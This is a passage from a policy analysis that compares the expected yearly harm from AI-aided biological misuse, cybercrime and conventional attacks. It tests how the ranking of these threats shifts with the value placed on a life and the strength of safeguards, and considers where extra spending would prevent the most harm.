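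The average for epidemics depends heavily on epidemics larger than any in living memory. Most of the sources Righetti compared imply an average of 1 million to 4.5 million deaths. Leaving out epidemics that kill more than 100 million people lowers that range to between 400,000 and 1.1 million. Forecasters, especially specialists, think a human-caused epidemic of that size is much less likely than the history of natural epidemics suggests. Accepting their view would lower the expected harm from biological misuse by more than half.

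### Changing the main inputs

The next table changes one input at a time and keeps the others at their starting values of $105 billion for biological misuse, $100 billion for cybercrime and $4.9 billion for conventional attacks.

| Input changed | New figure | Which threat comes first? |
|---|---|---|
| $3 million a death instead of $8.75 million | Biological $36 billion, conventional $1.7 billion | Cybercrime |
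| $1.3 million a death | Biological $16 billion, conventional $0.7 billion | Cybercrime |
| $11.2 million a death | Biological $134 billion, conventional $6.2 billion | Biological misuse |
| Low end of the biological interval | Biological about $9 billion | Cybercrime |
| AI also helps find a more dangerous virus | Biological about $440 billion | Biological misuse |
| Strong safeguards against biological misuse | Biological about $11 billion | Cybercrime |
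| Hacking without fraud, worms only | Cyber $1 billion to $10 billion | Biological misuse |
| Hacking without fraud, 20% rise in its total cost | Cyber about $60 billion | Biological misuse |

**Value per life.** All of these values come from sources that Righetti cites. The lowest, $1.3 million, scales the value of a life by income, and the highest is the top of the range in a review of many studies. The choice greatly affects the estimated harm. Righetti's appendix values the same average epidemic at $23 trillion in one place and $9 trillion in another, and the lower total matches a value of $3 million a death. The expected harm from biological misuse exceeds that from a 20 percent rise in cybercrime when each death is valued above about $8.3 million, which is just below the value Righetti chose.

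The low end of Righetti's range for biological harm is about 1,050 added deaths a year, which is the low estimate with better AI minus the low estimate without it. The same subtraction for the reviewers gives 450 deaths, fewer than a 10 percent rise in terrorism would add. Both figures are rough, because the difference between two low ends isn't exactly the low end of the difference. The range is just as wide in the other direction, with a top that Righetti puts at about $1 trillion a year.

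The worm estimate is too low for hacking as a whole because it covers only one kind of attack. The $60 billion estimate is 20 percent of the roughly $300 billion a year that businesses and public bodies lose or that organizations spend on prevention. It is probably too high, because some of that $300 billion is fraud. On either estimate, hacking without fraud ranks below the central estimate for biological threats.

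Righetti gives no estimate with safeguards in place. The $11 billion figure is based on the assumption that safeguards remove about nine-tenths of the added risk, as experts estimated in the Forecasting Research Institute's survey. That leaves about 1,300 of the 12,000 deaths. The survey asked about a somewhat different AI, so these figures are only illustrative.

Assuming strong safeguards for one threat and none for the others would also make the comparison unfair. Respondents to Halstead and Righetti's survey expected safeguards on AI models to reduce the risk of worms too, mostly by stopping less skilled attackers. More sophisticated attackers could probably get around them. Since no study applies the same safeguards to every threat, nobody knows how the order would change if companies and governments did everything they reasonably could.

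Cybercrime outranks conventional attacks on expected harm across a very wide range of assumptions, because a 1 percent rise in cybercrime does as much harm as a 10 percent rise in terrorism deaths. Even if cybercrime cost only $100 billion a year, the bottom of the published range, a 20 percent rise would add four times as much harm as that 10 percent rise in terrorism deaths. This ranking depends on counting fraud as cybercrime, because defenders' use of AI might cancel out the harm AI adds through hacking.

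An epidemic remains the worst case whatever dollar value is placed on a life, and fraud has caused the most harm so far unless each death is valued at far more than $8.75 million.

The ranking of biological misuse and cybercrime by expected harm reverses with modest changes to the value placed on a life, the strength of safeguards or the assumed rise in cybercrime.

Biological misuse outranks conventional attacks on the central estimates, whatever value is placed on a life. But if the low end of Righetti's range is combined with strong safeguards, biological misuse adds only about 110 deaths a year, close to the 112 that a 5 percent rise in deaths from explosives and vehicles could add. Someone who doubts that many people want to start an epidemic, and who trusts companies to protect their models, could therefore reasonably rank the two threats as equal.

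### Where would extra effort do the most good?

Even a perfect ranking of the threats by size would not show where extra money would prevent the most harm. Suppose one threat causes $100 billion of harm a year and another causes $5 billion, and that an extra $10 million would reduce the first by 0.01 percent or the second by 1 percent. The money would prevent $10 million of harm if spent on the larger threat and $50 million if spent on the smaller one, so it should go to the smaller one.

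One reason for such differences is that people tend to buy the cheapest and most effective protection first. The thousandth security guard at an airport prevents less harm than the first. So the value of extra effort depends partly on how much people already do, which is hard to find out for these threats.

Good spending figures exist only for cybersecurity. Market research firms put worldwide spending in 2024 at $155 billion, $193 billion or $244 billion. Lukosiute and colleagues use a midpoint of about $200 billion and assume that half pays for prevention and half for cleaning up after attacks. On those figures, an extra $10 million would raise spending on prevention by 0.01%. Nobody appears to have published comparable figures for the money or staff that governments and AI companies devote to countering AI-aided bombings, hacking and biological weapons.

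Cybersecurity spending is already high, but more could still be useful. Most of it comes from companies protecting themselves, and security firms can profit by selling them better AI tools. A small clinic that can't afford those tools may still be cheap to protect. But no company would bear more than a tiny part of the cost of an epidemic, so none has much reason to pay to prevent one. That is an argument for public money or regulation to prevent epidemics, even if their expected harm is no greater than that of cybercrime.

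Whether a safeguard is worth buying also depends on how likely the conditions behind an estimate are. A safeguard that costs $50 million a year and prevents 1 percent of the biological harm in Righetti's scenario would prevent 120 deaths, worth about $1 billion. If there is only a 10 percent chance that AI has the necessary abilities and that nothing else stops the attackers, the safeguard would prevent 12 expected deaths, worth $105 million, which is still more than it costs. If the chance is 2 percent, the benefit would be less than the cost.

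Righetti draws a similarly limited conclusion, that thousands of expected deaths a year justify action but must be weighed against other causes of death, such as natural pandemics. Righetti favors targeted measures that leave most uses of AI unrestricted, such as filters that block dangerous answers, and compares them to requiring seat belts instead of banning cars.

Moving effort from one threat to another also weakens defenses against the first, an effect that a comparison of extra spending leaves out. Conventional attacks may look like a small threat partly because the police already work hard to stop them. If moving investigators to other work cut the share of plots by adults they foil from 68 to 60 percent, the share that got through would rise from 32 to 40 percent, an increase of a quarter. That increase could easily do more harm than AI does in this category.

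An AI company that already pays people to test its models for help with pathogens and runs filters for dangerous conversations might be able to extend both to explosives at a modest cost. It would need separate specialists and tests, but the extra work could be worthwhile even if AI adds 20 times as much expected harm through biology as through explosives.
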